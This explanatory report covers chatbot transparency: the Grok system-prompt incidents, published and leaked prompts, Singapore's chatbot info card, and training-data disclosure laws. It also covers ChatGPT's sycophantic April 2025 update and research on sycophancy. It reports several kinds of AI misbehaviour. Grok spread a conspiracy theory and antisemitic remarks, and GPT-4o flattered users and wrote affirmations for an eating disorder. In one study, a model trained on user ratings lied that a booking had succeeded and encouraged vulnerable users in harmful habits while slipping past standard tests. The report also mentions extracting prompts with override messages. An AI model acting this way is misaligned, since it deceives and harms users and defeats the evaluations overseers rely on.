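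On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt early that morning. According to the company's statement, reproduced by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that the person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process.

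xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can see earlier versions of it, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without a review.
- It would have a team watching for problem answers around the clock.

The published files gave outsiders their first official view of Grok's instructions, including one to be "extremely skeptical", as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. The files did not explain what had happened on 14 May, because xAI had already restored the earlier prompt. The company also did not disclose exactly what the unauthorised change was or who had made it, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

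The only detailed account of the change came from Grok's own replies, according to which its prompt had told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". This fits what users saw, but a chatbot can generate a false system prompt as easily as a false citation. If a user asks why it keeps mentioning South Africa, a secret instruction is a plausible answer whether or not one existed.

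### The missing sentence of July 2025

In early July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". By then xAI was publishing Grok's prompt, and over the preceding weekend it had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked Grok's behaviour to this update and reported that xAI removed the line on Tuesday 8 July.

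xAI's own explanation, which it posted the following Saturday, was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes it as tracing the problem to a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours. These made Grok match the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

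One of the instructions that xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, searched the history of the published prompts and found that this sentence had never been there. Anyone relying on GitHub would have found the line from that weekend and reasonably concluded that it was the cause. That line may have contributed, but the old instructions had reached Grok by another route. xAI withdrew both on the same Tuesday, so outsiders can't use the timing to separate their effects.

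Willison blamed part of the problem on xAI updating the GitHub files by hand. He suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when xAI puts it into use. This would prevent delays and forgotten updates, but it would have caught the July problem only if it covered all software that can add instructions, including code that xAI thought it had retired.

Publication worked better for another problem that month. When people asked Grok 4, xAI's new model, for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's. In an explanation Willison quotes, xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but had been made by xAI, so it looked for a view that would match the company's. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". Anyone could read the new line on GitHub and test whether Grok's answers changed. But if the behaviour came from the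 model's own reasoning, as xAI's account implies, readers could not have predicted it from the earlier prompt.

### What companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI was still regularly publishing system prompts, including those for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the Grok account on X. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found no published system prompts for Google DeepMind's or Meta's most advanced systems.

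xAI's files were still public in 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing of the GitHub project, describes it as a year old. This does not show that xAI has kept the files up to date, because a project can stay online long after its owner has stopped maintaining it. A reader who wants to know how xAI instructs its current model should check the date of the latest change and whether there is a file for that model.

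Since August 2024, Anthropic has published Claude's core system prompt, but not the instructions for web search. It keeps earlier versions available, so readers can see what has changed.

OpenAI does not routinely publish ChatGPT's system prompt. Since May 2024, it has instead published the Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave. When instructions conflict, the Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic has a comparable document, Claude's constitution, which it uses in training.

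Unlike a system prompt, a behaviour specification describes how the company wants the model to behave, which may differ from how it behaves now. If ChatGPT flatters a user, the system prompt might show that OpenAI had asked for a warmer tone. The Model Spec would show that OpenAI considers the flattery a fault, because it includes an instruction not to flatter users. Somebody would still have to measure how often ChatGPT flatters users, since neither document shows this.

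Outsiders extract some of the prompts that companies have not published. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* describes a collection covering ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, including models released in 2026.

### What published instructions leave out

A system prompt is only one influence on a chatbot. Developers also shape much of its behaviour through training, which leaves no instructions for anyone to read. If xAI was right that Grok's prompt had not changed by April 2025, something else kept its answers soft on Musk and Trump. The Decoder suggested further training or an adjustment to the probabilities of certain outputs, but had no direct evidence of either. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls too.

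The published text can also differ from the text the model receives. xAI publishes templates with gaps that software fills in for each conversation, so the instructions may differ between users. Other software can add text too, as happened in July.

Instructions can be added and removed before most people notice. The old instructions were live for 16 hours. A researcher comparing the published prompt on 6 July with the one on 10 July would not have seen them in either, and a user who received an offensive reply in between could not have looked up the instructions behind it. A complete history would need to record the exact text in use at every moment, including any text that was never published.

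Even a complete history would not prove that the published text was the text in use. A user can check by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions in many separate chats. If it gives the same long text each time, and that text matches the published version, this is fairly good evidence that the published version is in use, because invented details would tend to vary. But the chatbot may have instructions to leave out part of the prompt, or it may make the same mistake every time.

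A provider could go further by attaching a digital fingerprint to each answer, a short code calculated from the prompt that changes if even one letter of the prompt changes. Users could compare it with the fingerprint of the published version, which would expose careless mismatches like the one in July. A dishonest provider could still attach the fingerprint of one prompt while using another. To rule that out, an independent auditor would need access to the provider's servers and a record of everything the model received.

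### Reasons for keeping instructions secret

Companies have some good reasons not to publish their system prompts. A prompt may describe how a chatbot should recognise dangerous requests, and someone who knows the exact wording can look for a request that it does not cover. A bank might not want customers to read how its chatbot decides when to suspect fraud. Prompts can also mention unreleased features or contain information about a particular user, which the company would have to remove before publishing.

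Secrecy gives little protection, though. People can often extract a prompt with messages designed to make the chatbot ignore its instructions, and the collections of leaked prompts suggest that determined people usually succeed. A company that stores a password in a prompt, or relies on nobody reading its safety rules, is taking a risk even if it keeps the prompt secret. A well-designed safeguard should still work when an attacker knows about it.

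The commercial argument for keeping instructions secret is stronger for deployers than for the companies that make the models. xAI loses little by publishing Grok's prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them, because a competitor who copies them still does not have the model. A small company that sells a legal or tutoring chatbot built on someone else's model may have little of its own except carefully written instructions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec accounted for this by barring models from repeating a developer's instructions word for word unless the developer had allowed it or the text was clearly not sensitive.

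Companies keep some instructions secret because publishing them would be embarrassing. A shop may not want customers to know that it told its chatbot to steer them towards the boilers in stock, but this is the instruction customers would most want to see. EU consumer law, which applies alongside Article 50, prohibits misleading omissions about a product or service, so it might already require the shop to disclose this instruction.

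Instead of publishing its whole prompt, the shop could simply state, "This assistant recommends only boilers we have in stock." That would give customers the information they need when they need it, without helping a competitor or an attacker. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test a statement this short, since their card also included the method and the chatbot's actual instructions. But customers are more likely to read one sentence beside the chat box than a file on GitHub.

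## Singapore's information card and the disclosure of data

A shop can state in one sentence that its chatbot recommends only boilers in stock, but customers may also want to know how reliable the chatbot is and what happens to their messages. In guidelines published in July 2026, Singapore asked companies to put this information on a single card. People can learn a good deal from the card about how a company handles their conversations, but they may learn much less about accuracy, because a company can follow the guidelines without measuring how often its chatbot is right.

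### What goes on the card

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the guidelines on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, compared the card to a medicine label. She said the information users need is often "scattered", according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026). Without the card, a user might have to look through terms of service, a privacy policy and several blog posts.

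The guidelines apply to chatbots that customers or the public use, including ChatGPT, companion apps such as Replika, and Singapore Airlines' customer service chatbot, Kris. They do not cover tools that only a company's own staff use. IMDA asks the deployer to write the card because users expect answers from the deployer first when something goes wrong. A library would therefore write the card for its chatbot even if an outside company had built it. The EU's rule on AI labels, by contrast, puts the duty on the provider.

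IMDA interviewed local chatbot users and based the card's four areas on what they wanted to know. A deployer should make at least one "substantive" disclosure in each area, meaning a concrete statement that users can act on. In the table, the reliability examples paraphrase IMDA's own, and the others are made up for a library's card.

| Area | A statement that would count | A statement that would not |
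|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot is for | "It answers questions about opening hours and borrowing. It cannot give legal advice." | "Your friendly library companion" |
| How reliable and safe it is | "It can make factual errors. Check its answers before using them for important decisions." | "We take safety seriously" |
| What happens to user data | "We delete conversations after 30 days and do not use them to train AI models." | "Your privacy matters to us" |
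| How to report a problem | "Press the flag beside an answer or ring the front desk. We reply within three working days." | "We welcome feedback" |

The minimum also covers where people find the card. When someone first opens the chatbot, the deployer should show a short safety statement with a clear link to the card. The statement has to be specific, for example that the chatbot can make mistakes and users should verify its output. After that, users should be able to reach the card from within the chatbot, and an information icon that opens a web page is enough.

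IMDA recommends language that someone with a secondary school education can follow. A card that mentions hallucinations should explain the term. The card should be ready by the time the public can use the chatbot, even in a trial version. Parents, for example, can then read it before letting a child use the chatbot.

### What a user could learn about accuracy

The model statement on reliability is much like the warnings that Italy obtained from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI. It is true and tells people what to do, so it passes IMDA's test. But two libraries could publish identical cards even if one's chatbot answered 94 of 100 questions correctly and the other's answered 60.

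Deployers can do better by following the optional suggestions in an annex to the guidelines, such as explaining when and how the chatbot tends to go wrong. The library could write, "Saturday closing times are sometimes out of date, so check the timetable page." Specific descriptions like this one helped people catch errors in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. The deployer of a specialised chatbot might also say which topics it has tried to make the chatbot more accurate on, what it did and how it knows this worked.

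Deployers can show IMDA's expected information on how well their safeguards work by publishing test results, describing their testing in words or giving an "assurance statement". IMDA does not expect numerical scores. This flexibility is reasonable because a small library may not have the staff to run a proper test, and "96 per cent accurate" means little on its own. "Our staff asked it 100 questions in May, and it got half of those about opening hours wrong" is more useful. But an assurance statement could be as empty as "independent experts have reviewed our safeguards".

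The flexibility conflicts with one of IMDA's aims, to let users compare chatbots. Users can easily compare whether two companies train models on conversations, since the answer is yes or no. But nothing in the guidelines leads two deployers to test accuracy on the same questions. IMDA also hopes that the public will hold deployers to what they say on their cards. But nobody can hold a library to the statement that its chatbot "can make factual errors", because that remains true however many errors the chatbot makes.

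Deployers also need to disclose only what is reasonably available to them, and need not vouch for upstream details they cannot verify, such as a model provider's internal safety tests. This is fair, because a library cannot inspect those tests and would only be repeating the provider's claims. But this does not excuse leaving out accuracy, which the library can measure without the provider's help by asking its own chatbot 100 questions and checking the answers against its own timetable.

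A card can also go out of date. IMDA suggests giving the date of the last update and reviewing the card about once a year. A deployer that switches to a very different model should update the card sooner, but may not need to for a minor upgrade that leaves capabilities and safeguards much the same. Yet even a minor upgrade can make a chatbot guess more when it lacks an answer, as happened between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

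### Who has promised a card

Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). Singapore's National Library Board and Health Promotion Board plan to refer to them for their own public chatbots. The Straits Times, however, reported that the six companies "will be rolling out" their own versions of the card. That would be a stronger commitment than using the guidelines as a reference, which a company could do by rewording its help pages.

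Five of the six gave statements of support, which IMDA published in an *Annex* to its announcement. DBS mentioned its customer chatbots, Joy and digibot, and Singapore Airlines said it would keep reviewing its safeguards. None of the five mentioned having published a card or gave a date for publishing one. The 12 months run until July 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure.

Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would require basic disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving healthcare, children or personal data. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied on 8 September that the guidelines were a voluntary baseline. The ministry said it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm might result and how well existing measures work, but it did not commit to making the card compulsory.

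### Conversations and training data

"How does this chatbot use data?" can be a question about the user's own messages or about the text used to train the model, and a good answer to one may not answer the other. Someone about to describe an illness to a chatbot needs to know who can read the conversation and how long the company keeps it. A novelist who has never used the chatbot may want to know whether its developer trained it on her books.

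IMDA wants Singapore's information card to cover what user data the deployer collects, who has access to it, whether the deployer uses conversations for training, and what choices users have, such as deleting a conversation or opting out of training. In IMDA's interviews, users raised concerns about data more often than most other concerns. Some feared targeted advertising, and others worried about confidential material from work. The card does not have to describe the model's original training data, but IMDA suggests naming the underlying model, which at least lets readers look up what its developer has published.

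Conversations with a chatbot can later become training data. On the same day as the card, Singapore's privacy regulator issued guidelines on using personal data in generative AI. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains in a separate note that when a company needs consent to train or fine-tune a large generative model on personal data, its notice must expressly address that use, and a general phrase such as "new product development" is not enough. Italy's Garante had objected to similarly vague wording in OpenAI's privacy policy in its since-annulled decision. Singapore's guidelines are advisory, like the card, but they interpret a binding law, so ignoring them is riskier for a company than not publishing a card.

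Deletion is harder to explain on a card than it looks. Suppose a user deletes a conversation about an illness after the company has copied it into a training set. The conversation disappears from the user's screen, but the copy may remain, and deleting that copy would not change a model that had learned from it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not disclose in their privacy policies whether or how they would remove a user's data from their training data after a deletion request. The statement "You can delete your conversations at any time" would probably count as a substantive disclosure in Singapore, but many readers would take it to promise more than it does.

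### Training-data summaries in the EU and California

Two laws require developers to publish information about training data. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that powers most chatbots, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. Penalties became possible in August 2026. Wan and colleagues point out that the duty applies whether or not the company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

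California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially modified them in 2022 or later. The developer must post the information on its website.

| Subject | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; for scraped websites, the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for small companies | Sources or owners of the datasets |
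| Size | Broad ranges for text, images and other types of content | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Copyright | Whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders, and how it respects their opt-outs | Whether the data include protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Data about people | Whether the provider used data from users of its services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
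| AI-generated data | Whether the provider used them, and from which models | Whether the developer used them |
| Dates | When the provider last collected data | When the developer collected the data and first used them |

The EU's summary is more concrete about websites, because developers list actual domain names under the Commission's template. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" without specifying how detailed it must be, so a developer might try to list only "publicly available web pages" as a source. AB 2013 is more direct on some other points. For example, a person with no technical knowledge can understand a plain statement that the data include personal information.

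Neither law gives individuals much certainty. The novelist may find the domain name of a website that hosts pirated books in the summary, but she can't tell from it whether the developer copied hers. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not have learned from a list of domain names why ChatGPT called him a murderer. The summaries are more useful to organisations with many works or people to protect, such as publishers and regulators, which can use a domain name as grounds for further questions.

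xAI challenged AB 2013 in a federal court in California in December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, which the state would destroy without compensation, and that the law forces it to speak against its will. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument is stronger for some items than for others. A competitor might learn something valuable from a detailed list of sources and their sizes, but it would gain very little from knowing that a training set contains copyrighted text, which is true of almost any large collection of web pages.

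### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers of foundation models disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, including chatbots.) Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have published three editions. The latest, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company satisfies most of them by disclosing a particular fact, such as the size of its training data, and gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

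The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven did, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

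The team also had an AI agent search for public information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, though people had to check its findings because some were irrelevant. Ordinary users are unlikely to find information that specialists missed after weeks on the task, which supports Teo's complaint about scattered information.

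| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages are not directly comparable, though they seem to support the title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

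The mix of companies changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. It may have lost some of those points because it did not supply information that a report would have included.

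But some of the decline is real. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model. It did not in 2025, though it still had the third-highest score.

### Where companies disclose least

Companies did worst on the indicators about the properties of their training data, where they earned an average of 15 per cent of the available points. These indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to rebuild the collection. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on them. Companies also scored low on how people use their models (25 per cent), computing power (26 per cent) and how they acquired their data (31 per cent). Although news reports had described many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers, only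 IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data.

Competition discourages companies from disclosing their data, and so do copyright lawsuits, in which a list of sources can become evidence against them. Although the whole industry faces these pressures, IBM earned every point for data and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the difference comes from each company's own choices.

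Customers may influence those choices. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), mainly sell to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it is more likely than someone chatting with a free app to ask where the data came from. The companies behind the best-known public chatbots scored much lower, including Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35) and xAI (14).

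A company's openness about one subject is also a poor guide to its openness about another. xAI earned three of the four points for disclosing how its model should behave, a category that includes the system prompt. It earned none for disclosing the sources or properties of its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26 overall.

### Why a high score does not mean correct answers

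None of the 100 indicators awards a point for correct answers. The closest, "capabilities evaluation", requires a company to test its model before release and publish the results when it releases the model. A company that reported 40 per cent accuracy would earn the same point as one that reported 90 per cent, and a company that published no results would not earn it, however good its model. IBM's score of 95 and OpenAI's score of 35 are therefore no reason to think that the IBM model assessed, Granite 3.3, answers more questions correctly than the OpenAI model, o3.

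Every indicator also counts equally. A company gets one point for publishing a chart of how its staff are organised and one for revealing whether its test questions also appeared in its training data, although the second matters much more to anyone interested in accuracy. If a model can answer 60 of 100 test questions and was trained on the other 40, with their answers, it might score 100 per cent on the test and do far worse on new questions. Twelve of the 13 companies published results for their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed overlap between test and training data, and only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

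Training-data disclosure could therefore make accuracy figures more trustworthy, though it would not improve the answers. The EU and California summaries don't go far enough for this, because neither law specifically requires developers to compare their training data with their test questions. A list of domain names might show that a developer had copied a site where people post exam answers, but not whether it had copied the answers to a particular test. Artificial Analysis keeps its test questions private, which makes them less likely to end up in training data.

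## User ratings and ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings in a new way to train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before the launch liked it. But once launched, it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

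### How the update reached ChatGPT

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published at the end of April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail, and Willison compared it to the report a good engineering team writes after an outage.

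OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each, it trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

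The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or say how much the ratings contributed. The ratings are therefore a likely cause, but not the only one.

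OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the launch.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good | None of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| An A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model | Users seemed to like it | It measured ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery can improve |
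| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody formally raised sycophancy |

OpenAI gave more weight to good A/B test results than to a few people's unease, and later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

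The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the meantime, the model had flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

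OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected it to be subtle, so users had no warning that the model's personality might change. The company later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

### How approval can outweigh quality

Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest answer, which points out the main flaw, has a quality of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of the people who rate it. A flattering answer has a quality of only 0.60 but gets a thumbs-up from 85 per cent. If the reward is quality plus *w* times approval, the two answers earn

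honest: 0.80 + 0.60*w*

flattering: 0.60 + 0.85*w*

The honest answer scores 0.20 higher on quality, and the flattering one scores 0.25 higher on approval. The flattering answer has the higher total when *w* is greater than 0.8, because 0.25*w* then exceeds 0.20. When *w* is 0.5, the honest answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 1.025. When *w* is 1, the totals are 1.40 and 1.45.

The same made-up answers show how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as OpenAI thinks happened in April. The weight on quality also varies in the table.

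| Change to the reward | Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.025 |
| More weight on approval | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 1.195 |
| Less weight on quality | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.845 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.015 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that the honest answer scored higher every time. To expose the problem, the team would have to test all the changes together and measure something other than approval.

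The flattering answer's reward is only slightly higher in the last row, but training can turn a small difference in reward into a strong tendency to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this for an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*β* × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. *β* measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either answer at first and the flattering one's reward is 0.05 higher, as it is when both weights are 1. The share of flattering answers then rises from 50 to 73 per cent if *β* is 20, and to 95 per cent if *β* is 60.

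If the model initially gives the flattering answer only 1 per cent of the time, the same push with *β* at 20 raises the share to less than 3 per cent. This fits a more general result in the paper that a model already confident of its answer, regardless of the user's opinion, has little room to become more sycophantic.

A company can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several drafts and showing the user the one with the highest reward. If the model writes four drafts, each with an even chance of being flattering, and flattering drafts get higher rewards, the user will see a flattering one about 94 per cent of the time.

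Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with both weights at 1, a penalty of 0.05 would make the rewards equal, so training would not change the balance between the two answers. They designed the penalty to stop sycophancy from increasing, so it would not remove sycophancy the model already had. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell when a user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to disagree with users who are right.

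### Models trained on simulated ratings

Before OpenAI released its update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the situations at the start, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

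In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. A thumbs-up at that moment reflects what the user believes, because the user does not find out about the missing ticket until later.

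Another setting was a therapy-like conversation in which some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happens because tailored answers get more approval. If 20 of 1,000 users approve of encouragement and the other 980 approve of good advice, a model that tailors its answers gets 1,000 thumbs-up, compared with 980 for giving everyone good advice.

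Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and they missed it entirely when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

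The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this feedback is unrealistic for most people, but argue that a small minority who respond this way would be enough to produce similar results. They also trained the model mainly on user ratings, whereas OpenAI added ratings to several other signals. The experiment shows that heavy reliance on ratings can produce more extreme behavior than ChatGPT users saw in April 2025.

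### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

People give sycophantic answers better ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. A 2025 preprint with the same title reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. In one example from The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors to such a park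 should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of them talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their actions, and the rest to one that did not. Afterwards, the people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about a point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends in other ways. Still, they rated its answers 9 per cent better, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

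In the other two experiments, participants read a reply to an imagined conflict. Those who read a sycophantic reply also became surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Across all three experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of participants who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

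These effects did not differ significantly between participants who thought the advice came from a person and those who thought it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI advice less but were just as influenced by it. This is consistent with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that an AI label did not make a persuasive chatbot less persuasive.

Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they had pressed the thumbs-up button, they would have sincerely meant that the advice was good. Asking users to rate more carefully would not solve the problem, because people in a quarrel are badly placed to judge whether a chatbot has been fair to the other side.

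The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured mostly what participants intended to do, and it is unknown whether they later reconciled with their friends and relatives.

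### How strong the preference is

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), found that raters' preference for flattery was limited and inconsistent. If raters always preferred flattery, almost any training on human preferences would produce flatterers. The study examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers, using an AI grader to distinguish agreement that the user deserved from agreement that the user did not. In the researchers' checks, the grader's verdicts matched people's about 92 per cent of the time.

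| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

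The last column covers only cases where the user's claim was wrong. It shows the share of preferred answers that agreed more minus the share that agreed less.

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where there was a preference for agreement, it was often strongest when the user had a point, and a chatbot should agree in those cases. But Chatbot Arena has the largest gap in the last column, and it is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings because its voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions, although they choose between two answers while a ChatGPT user rates one. The difference between the collections suggests that the results depend a great deal on whom a company asks and how.

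The study also found sources of sycophancy other than user ratings. Developers often have an AI judge score answers against written criteria during training. When the criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Criteria based on randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

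Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, adding a matching user profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

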